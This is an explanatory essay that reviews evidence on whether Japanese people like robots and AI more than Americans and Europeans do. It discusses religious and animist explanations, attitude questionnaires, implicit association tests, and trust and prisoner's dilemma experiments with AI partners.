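### Japan's own ends of the world

Japan has a long tradition of apocalyptic religion. Medieval Buddhists believed that the Buddha's teaching would pass through three ages, and that in the last, *mappō*, people could no longer reach enlightenment by their own efforts. Many in Japan dated its beginning to 1052. In 1260 the monk Nichiren warned the country's rulers that if they kept supporting false teachings, foreigners would invade. Mongol fleets attacked in 1274 and 1281.

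*Mappō* is a decline lasting thousands of years, so it is a poor match for the Book of Revelation. Later movements expected faster change. In 1866 farmers in several regions rose up in the name of *yonaoshi*, or "world renewal", and attacked the houses of moneylenders. From 1892 Nao Deguchi, a poor widow, proclaimed that a banished god was about to tear the world down and rebuild it. The government twice tried to crush Ōmoto, the religion that grew up around her.

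The most notorious case is Aum Shinrikyo. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, combined Buddhism with the Book of Revelation and predicted a world war that only his followers were likely to survive. He recruited scientists and engineers, and in March 1995 members of the group released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

So the premise that Japan has no story of catastrophe and salvation is wrong. Neither Asahara's prophecy nor the Book of Revelation contains a rebellion of machines. American writers added the machines, and Japanese writers had plenty of material to do the same.

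A weaker version of the explanation could still be true, since the two countries differ in how many people take such stories seriously. In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 39% of American adults said that humanity was living in the end times. In Japan, Ōmoto and Aum were always minority movements, and after 1995 talk of Armageddon may have reminded people of a terrorist group. But this version needs evidence that Americans who expect the end times are more afraid of AI. They might be less afraid if they trust God to decide when the world ends. The two survey studies that most directly tested the religious explanation didn't ask about this.

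### How old is Japanese animism?

Anthropologists have disputed the Japanese half of the argument. In *Robot Companions*, Gygi rejects the idea that a belief in spirits has continued unbroken from prehistory to the robot laboratory. Very little is known about early Shinto. Gygi traces the idea of Shinto as a gentle, egalitarian worship of nature to a group of Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s who wanted to reconnect the nation with its "true" original religion. One of them, Takeshi Umehara, dated that religion to a period that began some 14,000 years ago. Inken Prohl, a scholar of Japanese religion who examined these writings, concluded that the ancient Japanese were highly unlikely to have had a belief system that could usefully be called animistic.

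If Gygi is right, animism could still influence how people see robots today, since a recent idea can be as powerful as an old one. But animism would be only about as old as the industrial robot, so it could not have prepared the Japanese to welcome robots.

Gygi also shows how a story can change as scholars repeat it. In 1993 *Colors* magazine described a "Buddhist Monk Machine" at a cemetery in Yokohama. Geraci cited this description, and two later scholars used the machine as an example of Shinto thinking. Ben Hills, an Australian journalist, had visited the machine, and the people responsible for it told him that it never forgot an anniversary or made a mistake, and that customers got the service free.

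Jay Allen, a journalist who lives in Tokyo, objects more bluntly in *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does* (Allen, 2026). He writes that he cringed when he first heard the Shinto theory, which to him had a "stiff whiff of Orientalism". He points out that AI is popular with many Americans too, and that nobody explains this by Puritan ideas of good and evil. The theory could be condescending and still be true, but his criticism fairly describes most popular articles, which explain Japanese attitudes by religion and American attitudes by a film. It is less fair to Geraci, who explains Americans by their religion at much greater length than he explains the Japanese.

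The theory also appears in Japan. *Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People* (Takanishi, 2011), a Japanese account of the country's robots, includes among its themes "a unique religious view", a peaceful history, traditional mechanical dolls, comics and "the Japanese use of the brain". The last theme belongs to nihonjinron, the genre that explains Japan by a supposedly unique national character.

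Geraci has become more cautious about large contrasts. In *A Hydra-Logical Approach*, he complains that scholars of religion and technology are still too fond of sorting their subject into types. He says they should recognise that religion, science and technology may or may not share the same aims in a given case.

### Is it wrong to shoot at a robot?

*Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, by Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), reports a survey of 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan, nearly all aged between 20 and 60. The researchers studied whether people see a robot as a moral patient, a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake.

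Participants looked at pictures of three humanoid robots, then judged 13 situations on a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). In one, a person keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. In others, someone yells at a robot about the food it has cooked, or leaves a robot out in the rain. The researchers called the result "moral care" for robots.

The researchers measured animism with statements about attachment to objects, such as feeling pity for something when throwing it away after long use, and with questions about whether things like the ocean, a car or a robot have minds of their own. A separate scale measured anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the most important thing in the world. Participants also reported their supernatural beliefs and how often they visited a church, temple or shrine.

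Japanese participants scored an average of 0.54 standard deviations higher on moral care than Americans. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average Japanese participant would have scored higher than about 70% of the Americans. The next table compares the averages and each measure's link with moral care. A link of 0.19 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on that measure scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on moral care, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, empathy and experience of robots.

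| Measure | Which country scored higher | Link with moral care, United States | Link with moral care, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | No difference | −0.07 | +0.19 |
| Anthropocentrism | United States, by 0.34 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Supernatural belief | United States, by 1.07 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Visits to religious places | United States, by 0.76 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

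This is the best evidence for the religious explanation, and it supports part of it. Japanese people who feel sorry for objects such as an old coat also tend to think it wrong to shoot at a robot, while Americans who put humanity at the centre of things tend to object less. When Ikari and colleagues considered these values and religious belief together, belief no longer made a significant difference, which suggests that religion influences attitudes to robots through these values.

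But the Japanese were no more animist than the Americans, and a trait equally common in two countries cannot by itself explain a difference between them. The countries differ in whether animism goes along with concern for robots, and something other than animism must explain that. However, the researchers left out the part of their animism scale about divinity in nature because it was too closely tied to Shinto. That made the comparison fairer to Americans, but it may also have removed the kind of animism in which the Japanese score higher.

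Anthropocentrism differs between the countries, and Ikari and colleagues call it the main driver of the gap in moral care, but their figures make this doubtful. Multiplying the difference in anthropocentrism (0.34) by its link to moral care among Americans (0.22) gives about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly a seventh of the gap. Using the Japanese link, it would explain even less.

It is also unclear what the rest of the gap consists of. The survey had no matching questions about cruelty to people or damage to ordinary property, so a participant who disapproves of shouting at a robot cook may disapprove of shouting in general. The researchers controlled for empathy, which predicted moral care more strongly than animism did even in Japan, but this does not rule out stricter Japanese standards of public behaviour as an explanation.

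Moral concern for robots is also different from liking them, since a person could think it wrong to torment a robot and still not want one at home.

### The same question about AI, in Sweden and Japan

Persson, Laaksoharju and Koga (2021), in *We Mostly Think Alike*, tested both the religious explanation and the one from fiction, and found no clear support for either. They surveyed 1,818 people online in Japan and 137 in Sweden, a rich and largely secular country with a Lutheran past. They asked whether people within each country who held animist beliefs were also less negative about AI. They did not compare the two countries' attitudes to AI, because neither sample represented its population.

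The researchers measured attitudes with a standard questionnaire about robots, replacing "robot" with "AI". The answers fell into three groups, covering everyday uses of AI, hypothetical ones (such as AI that has emotions), and emotional relationships with AI. To measure animism, they asked whether things such as a mosquito, a tree, the sun, a car and a house were alive, which they defined as having consciousness, feelings, thoughts or intentions. In Japan 44% of participants attributed life to natural phenomena or man-made objects, compared with 26% in Sweden.

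A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. Among Japanese participants, the correlation between animism and negative attitudes was 0.10 for everyday uses, 0.01 for hypothetical uses and −0.10 for emotional relationships. More animist participants were therefore very slightly more negative about everyday AI and very slightly less negative about AI companions. In Sweden, none of the three correlations was statistically significant.

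Participants' views on whether films and comics portray AI well or badly were also almost unrelated to their own attitudes, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.06 in Japan. General anxiety about job prospects predicted attitudes much better. More anxious people were more negative about everyday AI, and the correlation was nearly identical in the two countries, at 0.34 in Japan and 0.35 in Sweden. This fits the explanation that Japanese factory workers accepted robots in 1982 because their jobs were safe.

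The study has serious weaknesses. With only 137 Swedes, a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest link. Many of the Japanese participants were students or staff interested in AI, or their acquaintances. The question about films worked badly. Japanese participants ticked an average of only 0.3 of three famous titles, *Astro Boy*, *Doraemon* and *Ghost in the Shell*, which is hard to believe. Persson and colleagues also doubt whether their animism questions captured what matters in Shinto, since someone can thank a needle for its service without thinking that it has intentions.

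This last point may help explain why the two studies disagree. Ikari and colleagues measured affection for objects as well as beliefs about their minds, then asked about cruelty to humanoid robots. Persson and colleagues measured only the belief that things literally have minds, then asked about AI in general. A habit of being kind to things could easily extend to a small robot without affecting what someone thinks of software. If so, animism is more likely to explain attitudes to robots than attitudes to AI risk.

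### Habit without belief

Defenders of the religious explanation can reasonably answer some of these criticisms by pointing out that people can absorb religious ideas without calling themselves religious. Few Japanese people call themselves Shintoists. In Ikari and colleagues' sample, 2% did, and nearly three-quarters said they were not religious. Yet Yam and colleagues report that more than 80% of the population takes part in some Shinto practices. Geraci cites Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religions, who often met people who told him that Japanese religion no longer existed. Reader thinks such people pick up religious ideas and activities from society without recognising them as religious. A woman who bows at a shrine at New Year because her family always has may have learned there how to treat objects, even if she would tell a pollster she is not religious.

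Traditions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Yam and colleagues cite research in China that found people from regions with a history of growing rice still tend to think differently from people from wheat regions.

If religion shapes attitudes through practice, however, people who practise more should show a stronger effect. In the Japanese sample, those who visited shrines and temples more often cared no more about robots than those who stayed away, and they were barely more animist. Counting visits is a crude measure, because many people go as tourists or to please relatives. A defender of the religious explanation could suggest better measures, such as whether a person grew up with a household altar or has ever taken a doll to a temple for its last rites. Without such a measure, the claim that religion has invisibly influenced everyone in Japan cannot be tested.

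Close observation of people with robots suggests that they respond to how a robot behaves rather than apply a religious belief. The anthropologist Akinori Kubo spent time with owners of Aibo robot dogs. At one meeting, a dog walked up to a paper screen, looked around and put its head through it. The owner put this down to the dog's reckless character, where an engineer would have blamed the sensors. The owner was responding to a dog that had moved about and done something nobody told it to do. Kubo did not think the owner was applying a Japanese belief that everything is alive.

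Gygi argues from such cases that an object seems alive when someone handles it so skilfully that it becomes part of the body, or when it does not do what its owner wants. Americans and Europeans have the second experience when a car will not start. Japan has unusually elaborate techniques for making objects seem alive, including ceremonies that "open the eyes" of Buddhist statues. But people there still regard a statue that moves as a miracle, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought all objects were alive.

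Gygi describes two people who enjoyed robots because the robots had no inner self, which does not fit the idea that the Japanese like robots because robots have souls. A disabled visitor to a public event wept with joy when a lifelike android named ASUNA held their gaze. People usually looked away or stared, and the visitor knew that the android was not secretly judging them. A Japanese friend of Gygi's, after watching small robots dance and fall over, said that the robots were cuter than children or animals because they had no ego.

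### Rival mechanisms

Yam and colleagues review several other reasons why East Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners. One is the way the media and the government present robots. Another is contact with real machines, since people tend to like what they know. A third is that East Asians may pay more attention to relationships and so judge a machine by whom it helps or harms, while Westerners may judge it on its own and see a rival. The reviewers favour a combined explanation, in which religion encourages friendly stories about robots and the stories encourage acceptance, but they acknowledge that most of these mechanisms are untested.

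Ikari and colleagues' data partly test whether contact with robots explains the gap in moral care. Their Japanese and American participants reported the same amount of experience with robots and stories about robots, so experience cannot account for the gap. In both countries, people with more of this experience cared slightly less about how others treat robots, perhaps because knowing how robots work makes them harder to pity.

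Religion and culture can also make Asians less willing to accept robots. Yam and colleagues suggest that people who follow the Confucian duty to care for their parents may reject robots in nursing homes. If the same traditions can lead people to either welcome or reject robots, a theory based on those traditions has to predict which response to expect for each job.

South Korea is a useful check on the religious explanation because more than a quarter of its people are Christians, compared with about 1% in Japan. When researchers asked parents in Spain, South Korea and Japan about robots that teach children, the Spanish parents were the most negative, as the explanation predicts. But the Korean parents were more willing than the Japanese to accept the robots. Yam and colleagues link this to online learning already being common in Korea.

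## Tests of liking and fear: attitude scales and reaction times

Explaining Japan's fondness for robots by fiction or religion makes sense only if the Japanese are fonder of robots than Americans are. Researchers have been testing this since about 2004, mostly with questionnaires about explicit attitudes and occasionally with timed tests of implicit ones. The results conflict, and the differences between the countries are usually small.

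### Fourteen statements

Most of the questionnaire studies use the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, or NARS, which Tatsuya Nomura and other researchers in Japan developed. The HRI Scale Database (2024), a university catalogue of questionnaires about robots, lists its 14 statements. People mark each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements fall into three groups:

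- Six are about dealing with a robot, such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot."
- Five are about robots' influence on society, such as "I am concerned that robots would be a bad influence on children."
- Three are about robots and emotions, such as "I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions." Agreeing with this one lowers the score.

A higher score means a more negative attitude. Someone who adores robots and someone who doesn't mind them could both score low, so the scale is better at detecting dislike than love. It is also a weak measure of concern about AI catastrophe, because researchers combine answers to a statement that robots will dominate society with answers about children and over-dependence.

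Christoph Bartneck, a robotics researcher then working in the Netherlands, worked with Nomura's group on some of the first cross-cultural comparisons. In *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005), they gave the scale to 24 Dutch people, 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands and 53 Japanese people, most of them students. The Japanese were more worried than the others about robots' influence on society, although the researchers had expected them to be especially positive.

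*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) added Americans to the comparison in a larger survey of 467 people from seven countries, including 135 from Japan and 59 from the United States. Americans averaged 1.49 on dealing with robots, 2.32 on society and 2.77 on emotions, compared with 1.75, 2.63 and 2.84 for the Japanese. The Japanese were slightly more negative on all three, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The survey is decent evidence that the Japanese don't like robots much more than Americans do, but weak evidence that Americans like them more.

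The Japanese participants were significantly less negative than the Germans about dealing with robots and about robots' influence on society, though more negative about robots with emotions. So whether Japan looks friendlier to robots than "the West" depends partly on which Western country researchers choose and whom they ask. About half of the 467 participants came from online forums for fans of the robot dog Aibo, and forum members were much less negative than the other participants. About 60% of the Japanese participants but only 38% of the Germans came from the forums, which may account for part of the gap between the two groups.

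Bartneck and colleagues suggested that the Japanese see robots more often, especially in the media, and so know more about their shortcomings. This is plausible, but other writers use the same exposure to explain why the Japanese like robots. The survey's own data also count against it, since forum members who had played with an Aibo were less worried about robots than those who had not.

### How the reaction-time test works

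People may give the answer they think is expected, or repeat what everyone says if they are unsure what they feel. *Does Japan really have robot mania* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) describes a possible case of the second. Robotics researchers in Japan often told interviewers that Shinto animism was a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none of them admitted to believing in animism.

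MacDorman and colleagues therefore added the Implicit Association Test, which the American psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues introduced in 1998. A participant sits at a computer and sorts whatever appears on the screen by pressing one of two keys, as fast as possible. In the version about pleasantness, the test has five rounds:

1. The participant sorts pictures, pressing E for a robot and I for a human.
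2. The participant sorts words, pressing E for an unpleasant word and I for a pleasant one.
3. Pictures and words appear in a mixed order. E now means "robot or unpleasant", and I means "human or pleasant".
4. The participant sorts only pictures again, with the keys swapped, so that E means human and I means robot.
5. Pictures and words appear together again. E means "human or unpleasant", and I means "robot or pleasant".

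In this basic design, only the mixed rounds, the third and the fifth, count towards the result. Someone who associates humans with pleasant things more strongly than they do robots should find the third round easier. Half of the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, so that practice does not favour either pairing. Greenwald's team first tried the method on flowers and insects, and people were faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words.

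Here are some made-up times for one participant, with four answers per round instead of the usual dozens:

| Which picture shares a key with pleasant words | Times in milliseconds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Human (round 3) | 460, 580, 820, 940 | 700 |
| Robot (round 5) | 560, 660, 900, 1,000 | 780 |

The participant was 80 milliseconds slower, on average, when robots shared a key with pleasant words. The standard deviation of all eight times, which measures how widely they vary, is about 200 milliseconds. Researchers divide the gap by this standard deviation to get a score called D, here 80 ÷ 200, or 0.40. This adjusts for the fact that some people are generally slow and erratic. Another participant with the same gap but a standard deviation of 400 milliseconds would have a D of only 0.20.

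D runs from −2 to 2. By a common rule of thumb, about 0.15 is a slight preference, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. Our participant's score of 0.40 is therefore a moderate preference for humans. The score is relative, so a person who likes robots but likes people more could get 0.40, as could a person who dislikes both but dislikes robots more.

The score also doesn't show what someone really believes, because people can pick up associations from their culture without agreeing with them. MacDorman and colleagues give the example of heavy drinkers, who associated alcohol with negative things in the standard test but with positive things in a version designed to capture personal preferences. Similarly, an American who has watched films like *The Terminator* could easily associate robots with danger and still want one.

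### Professors in Indiana and Osaka

MacDorman and colleagues emailed random samples of faculty at Indiana University in the United States and Osaka University in Japan. The participants included 479 people from Indiana and 237 from Osaka, though about a quarter of participants did not finish everything. They took two timed tests, one using pleasant and unpleasant words and the other using pictures of weapons and harmless objects. Robots and humans appeared only as black silhouettes, to hide the humans' race. Participants also answered direct questions about robots and people.

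Men made up 52% of the American group and 95% of the Japanese group, so the fairest comparison is between the men in each group. In the table, a positive safety rating means "safe" and a negative one means "threatening".

| Question or test | Range | Japanese men | American men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers robots to people | −3 to 3 | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth towards robots | −5 to 5 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
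| Warmth towards people | −5 to 5 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Finds robots more threatening than people | −3 to 3 | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| Safety of robots | −5 to 5 | 0.02 | −0.51 |
| Safety of people | −5 to 5 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Timed test: humans with pleasant words | −2 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Timed test: robots with weapons | −2 to 2 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

When asked directly, the Japanese professors felt slightly warmer towards robots than the Americans did, by half a point on an 11-point scale, but they still preferred people. The timed test of pleasantness found no difference between the two groups. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that the Japanese have a deep affection for robots, because the test should have been able to detect affection that people were too embarrassed to report.

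The result for weapons fits the popular claim better. Both groups associated weapons with robots more than with humans, and the association was significantly stronger among Americans. However, the gap between the countries was only 0.08, smaller than the 0.12 gap between older and younger participants. The stronger American association also need not be a sign of fear. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japan had invested heavily in social robots while more American money had gone into defence work. An American professor might link robots with weapons because the army buys robots.

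Oddly, the same Americans said that people were more threatening than robots, and more firmly than the Japanese did. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that participants think of robots as controllable and people as not, and that violent crime made Americans warier of people. The US murder rate was about five times Japan's in 2005. But when the American men rated robots and people separately, they contradicted this by rating people as safer. Answers to the different questions were so inconsistent that the researchers could not combine them into one score, which is a reason to be careful with any of them.

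Part of the problem may be that participants had different robots in mind. People who knew nothing about robots felt much warmer towards them (1.53) than people with some knowledge (0.45). MacDorman and colleagues suspect that the first group was thinking of film characters, while those who worked with robots were thinking of laboratory equipment. A person can enjoy programming a robot arm without feeling any warmth towards it.

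If Japanese professors are no fonder of robots than American professors are, something else must explain why Japan has so many robots. MacDorman and colleagues report a suggestion from Sara Kiesler, an American researcher on people and technology, that Japan trained large numbers of robotics engineers for its factories and these engineers then looked for new uses for their skills. This explanation does not require the public to have any special feeling for robots. MacDorman and colleagues compare the engineers to American lawyers, who have helped to create demand for lawsuits.

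Professors are an unusual group, and those who answer an email about robots are probably even more unusual. The study also dates from 2008, when hardly anyone had talked to a capable machine. It would be worth repeating with a cross-section of people in both countries.

### The same method in Japan and the Netherlands

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) came closest to a replication, but with Dutch participants instead of Americans. The researchers recruited 669 people for two online experiments, but only about 320 finished both the NARS and the timed tests. More than half of the Japanese recruits dropped out or had technical problems, and those who stayed may have been more patient with computers than most people.

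Diana and colleagues concluded that the Japanese had a more positive explicit attitude to robots than the Dutch, but the evidence is weak. The overall difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance in both experiments (p = 0.051 and 0.086). The Dutch were clearly more negative only about robots and emotions in the first experiment, and only about dealing with robots in the second. A real difference between the countries ought to appear on the same topic in both experiments.

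In the timed tests, Japanese and Dutch participants both slightly preferred humans, with no significant difference between them. The average D score for robots was 0.19 among the Japanese and 0.33 among the Dutch in the first experiment, and 0.29 and 0.25 respectively in the second. In both studies, then, implicit attitudes favoured humans about as much in Japan as in the comparison countries.

Diana and colleagues also checked whether people who criticised robots in the questionnaire preferred humans in the timed test. The correlations were modest among the Dutch, between 0.23 and 0.31, and close to zero among the Japanese. This may be because Japanese participants know their country's reputation for liking robots and answer accordingly. They may also have imagined one sort of robot while filling in the questionnaire and then seen a different sort in the pictures.

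The timed test may also be at fault. Critics object that it may partly measure familiarity, and that it forces people to treat robots and humans as opposites, which they need not be. Diana and colleagues write that implicit measures like this one predict behaviour better than questionnaires do, whereas MacDorman and colleagues call them "just one more source of evidence". Neither study can settle this disagreement, because neither team observed how participants behaved with a robot.

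### Toy dogs and androids

Studies probably conflict largely because they used different robots. Bartneck (2008), in *Who like androids more*, showed 18 pictures to 54 Americans and 58 Japanese and told them they all showed robots. Three showed toys such as Aibo, and three showed humanoids with visible machinery, such as Honda's Asimo. The other 12 showed androids, computer-generated women and real fashion models.

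Americans rated the pictures higher overall, at 4.55 out of 7 against 4.27 for the Japanese. But the Japanese liked the toys and humanoids more, while the Americans liked the humanlike faces more. The American lead therefore depends on the choice of pictures, two-thirds of which looked like women. If Bartneck had shown only toys and humanoids, he would have reported that the Japanese like robots more. He expected a repeat of the study ten years later to produce different results.

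*Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) found almost the reverse. In the first experiment, 250 Americans and 143 Japanese each saw one of three home robots and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel dealing with it. The researchers converted these ratings into a comfort score from 0 to 10.

| Robot | How humanlike it looks, out of 100 | Comfort, United States | Comfort, Japan |
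|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo, a tabletop device | 1 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Kuri, a small robot on wheels | 23 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Nadine, an android with skin and hair | 97 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Americans were significantly more comfortable than the Japanese with the two simple robots. The difference for Nadine was not significant in this experiment, but in a second one Americans were much less comfortable with her than the Japanese were (3.3 against 5.2). The second experiment also included a photograph of the woman Nadine was modelled on, and people in both countries were less comfortable with it when the woman was labelled a robot.

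Differences in the questions may explain some of the disagreement with Bartneck. His participants rated faces, which he had chosen to be reasonably beautiful, on scales from awful to nice and from unfriendly to friendly. Castelo and Sarvary asked people to imagine encountering a machine that would be kept in their home. A person can find an android's face friendly and still not want to encounter the android at home.

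In their third experiment, Castelo and Sarvary described Pepper, a humanoid that greets customers in shops, either as able to understand and express emotions or as unable to. Describing it as emotional lowered Americans' comfort from 6.8 to 5.9 but raised Japanese participants' comfort from 5.0 to 5.6. The Japanese participants also agreed more that robots have a soul, averaging 2.9 out of 10 against the Americans' 0.7, though 2.9 is still nearer to "not at all" than to "completely". This gives the religious explanation some support, unlike the results of Ikari and colleagues, who found equal levels of animism in the two countries.

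An earlier experiment, which Castelo and Sarvary mention, also gave a robot humanlike traits. Researchers recruited 180 adults in large cities in each country, none of them engineers or professors. Everyone saw photographs of the same robot and read that it had developed two, four or six traits, either all good, such as curiosity and friendliness, or all bad. Americans felt more comfortable with the robot than the Japanese did and expected it to perform better. Contrary to the popular claim about American fear, they were also more confident that it would stay under control.

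Japanese participants were more comfortable with the good robot than the bad one after reading about only two traits, whereas Americans clearly distinguished between them only after reading about six. Each version had just 30 readers per country, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Americans' greater overall comfort is a more reliable finding, and it is consistent with the Pepper result. Although emotions made Americans less comfortable with Pepper, their average comfort was still slightly higher than that of Japanese participants.

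### The Frankenstein questionnaire

The British–Japanese comparisons show that survey results depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who answers them. The comparisons started from another idea of Frédéric Kaplan, the French researcher who had worked at Sony. He thought that Western culture, unlike Japanese culture, treats creating an artificial person as a transgression in itself, as in *Frankenstein*.

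In *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues began in 2011 by asking 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan to describe in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread. About half of the British expressed no negative feeling, compared with 29% of the Japanese. The Japanese were also much more likely to mention harm to social life or to people's minds, such as laziness. But the British objected more to giving robots work that needs human qualities, such as caring or making decisions, while the Japanese more often wanted to keep robots out of crime and war.

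The researchers built the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire from these answers. They wanted statements from both countries because the NARS was based only on Japanese answers, so it might lack measurement invariance, meaning it might not measure the same thing in Britain as in Japan. They then used the new questionnaire twice and got opposite results.

*The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire* (Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn, 2013) compared 146 people from Western countries with a similar number from Japan. The Japanese were more negative about humanoid robots and had less trust in their makers. Both groups disagreed on average with statements calling the development of such robots blasphemous, but the Japanese disagreed less strongly. This counts against the idea that Christianity makes Westerners see robots as an offence against God.

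Two years later, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn reported in *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* that the British were more negative about humanoid robots than the Japanese. They found no difference between the two groups on blasphemy, and no link between religious commitment and attitudes to the robots.

Differences between the samples may explain the reversal. In 2013, the researchers recruited their Western participants through social media and a university's internal website, which probably attracted people curious about robots. The later survey was a better-controlled comparison, though still a small one. A company recruited 100 people in each country, half in their twenties and half in their fifties.

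The statements also changed. In one version, people rated their agreement that robot makers *will* compensate accident victims, and in the other that they *should*. Agreement counted as a negative attitude in both versions, because people who agreed also tended to agree with gloomier statements. But someone who believes that a company will pay for its robot's mistakes is expressing confidence in the company. Small changes in wording like this can easily move an average by more than the gap between two countries.

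### A cleaning robot in 2026

More recent surveys have not shown Japan to be unusually fond of robots either. Kanya (2024), in *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction*, a thesis that includes Austria in the comparison, found no support for Japan's reputation as the more robot-friendly country. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space*, asked 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan about an autonomous street cleaner, roughly a metre long, that has no face and needs no conversation. Participants saw it in a single picture.

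Germans averaged 5.7 out of 7 and the Japanese 5.4 when asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. Both groups seemed quite happy with the idea, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The Japanese reported more fear (2.8 against 2.2) and felt more emotionally threatened (3.2 against 2.4), but also expected to enjoy the encounter slightly more.

Response style may explain some of these differences. The Japanese averages were closer to the middle of the scale for both acceptance and fear, as they would be if Japanese participants avoided strong answers. That would make them look both less welcoming and more frightened, but it would not explain why they expected more enjoyment.

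Zeng and colleagues also used a statistical method to estimate from the survey answers which attitudes influence others. In both countries, people accepted the robot more readily if they thought that others would approve of it. Beyond that, acceptance in Germany depended directly on whether people found the robot useful and interesting, and in Japan on whether they trusted it and were not afraid of it. A one-off survey is weak evidence of cause and effect. But if the pattern is right, a Japanese city that wants people to accept its cleaning robots would do better to show that they are safe than to assume that Japanese people love robots.

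## An experiment on exploiting a machine: cooperation games in both countries

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared how 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States treated an AI partner when they could make money by cheating it. The Americans took advantage of a cooperative AI much more often than of a cooperative person, while the Japanese treated the two more alike. This is probably the best evidence for the popular claim that comes from behaviour rather than from what people tell researchers, but it shows how people treat machines, not whether they trust or fear them.

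### The two games

Each participant played one game, once, with an anonymous partner. A point was worth ¥2 in Japan and two cents in the United States.

In the Trust Game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate by letting the second player decide. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 for herself and leaves her partner with nothing.

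Suppose an AI moves first and a woman in Nagoya moves second. The AI risks a safe 30 points by letting her decide. She can take ¥140 and leave the AI the same amount, or take ¥200 and leave it nothing. If she takes the ¥200, she exploits the AI's cooperation for an extra ¥60. She can't be doing so to protect herself, because the AI has already moved.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or "defect":

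| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 70 points each | You get 0, partner gets 100 |
| You defect | You get 100, partner gets 0 | 30 points each |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does: 100 points instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 30 points each when they could have had 70. A player who defects while expecting the AI to cooperate is exploiting it. If the prediction is right, the player gets $2.00 instead of $1.40 and the AI gets nothing. Defecting would be self-defence if the player expected the AI to defect, so the researchers also asked players to predict their partner's choice.

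Karpus and colleagues made a very simple "AI" by recording how often people cooperated with other people and programming it to cooperate with the same probability. They told participants that it was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. The Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021. The American data came from an earlier paper, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), whose participants played these two games in early 2019. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so few participants in either country can have had much experience of a capable AI.

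### Who cooperated

The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated.

| Game and role | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, first player | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust Game, second player | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

The big difference is in the second row. Two-thirds of the Americans exploited an AI that had cooperated with them, but only a quarter exploited a person who had done so. In Japan, the figures were 44% and 34%.

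Expecting the AI to cheat does not explain why the Americans exploited it. Among second players in the United States, 83% had predicted that the AI would cooperate, about the same as for a human partner (79%). Japanese second players were a little more doubtful about the AI, with 70% predicting that it would cooperate and 82% predicting that a human would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 45% of the Japanese and 51% of the Americans expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 48% and 59% for a human.

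The first row comes closest to measuring trust, because the first player has to rely on a partner who could let them down. With an AI partner, the two countries were almost the same, at 79% and 78%. So Japanese participants treated the machine better than American participants did without trusting it more.

Karpus and colleagues go too far when they write that the exploitation of AI is "absent in Japan". Japanese second players cooperated less with the AI than with people, by ten percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that, with both games combined, they had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they saw in Japan.

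We can be much more confident that the gap between cooperation with humans and with AI was smaller in Japan. In the American Trust Game, there were about three cooperators for every defector when the partner was human, and about one for every two when it was an AI. The odds of cooperating with an AI were therefore roughly a sixth of the odds with a human. In Japan they were about two-thirds. The difference between the countries was statistically significant (p = 0.006), and remained so after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory or economics.

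The Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker evidence because the gap between cooperation with humans and with AI did not differ significantly between the countries. Among players who expected the AI to cooperate, 70% of the Japanese and 54% of the Americans cooperated too. The Japanese treated humans and AI equally both because they cooperated with the AI more often than the Americans did, by six percentage points, and because they cooperated with humans less often, by eight points.

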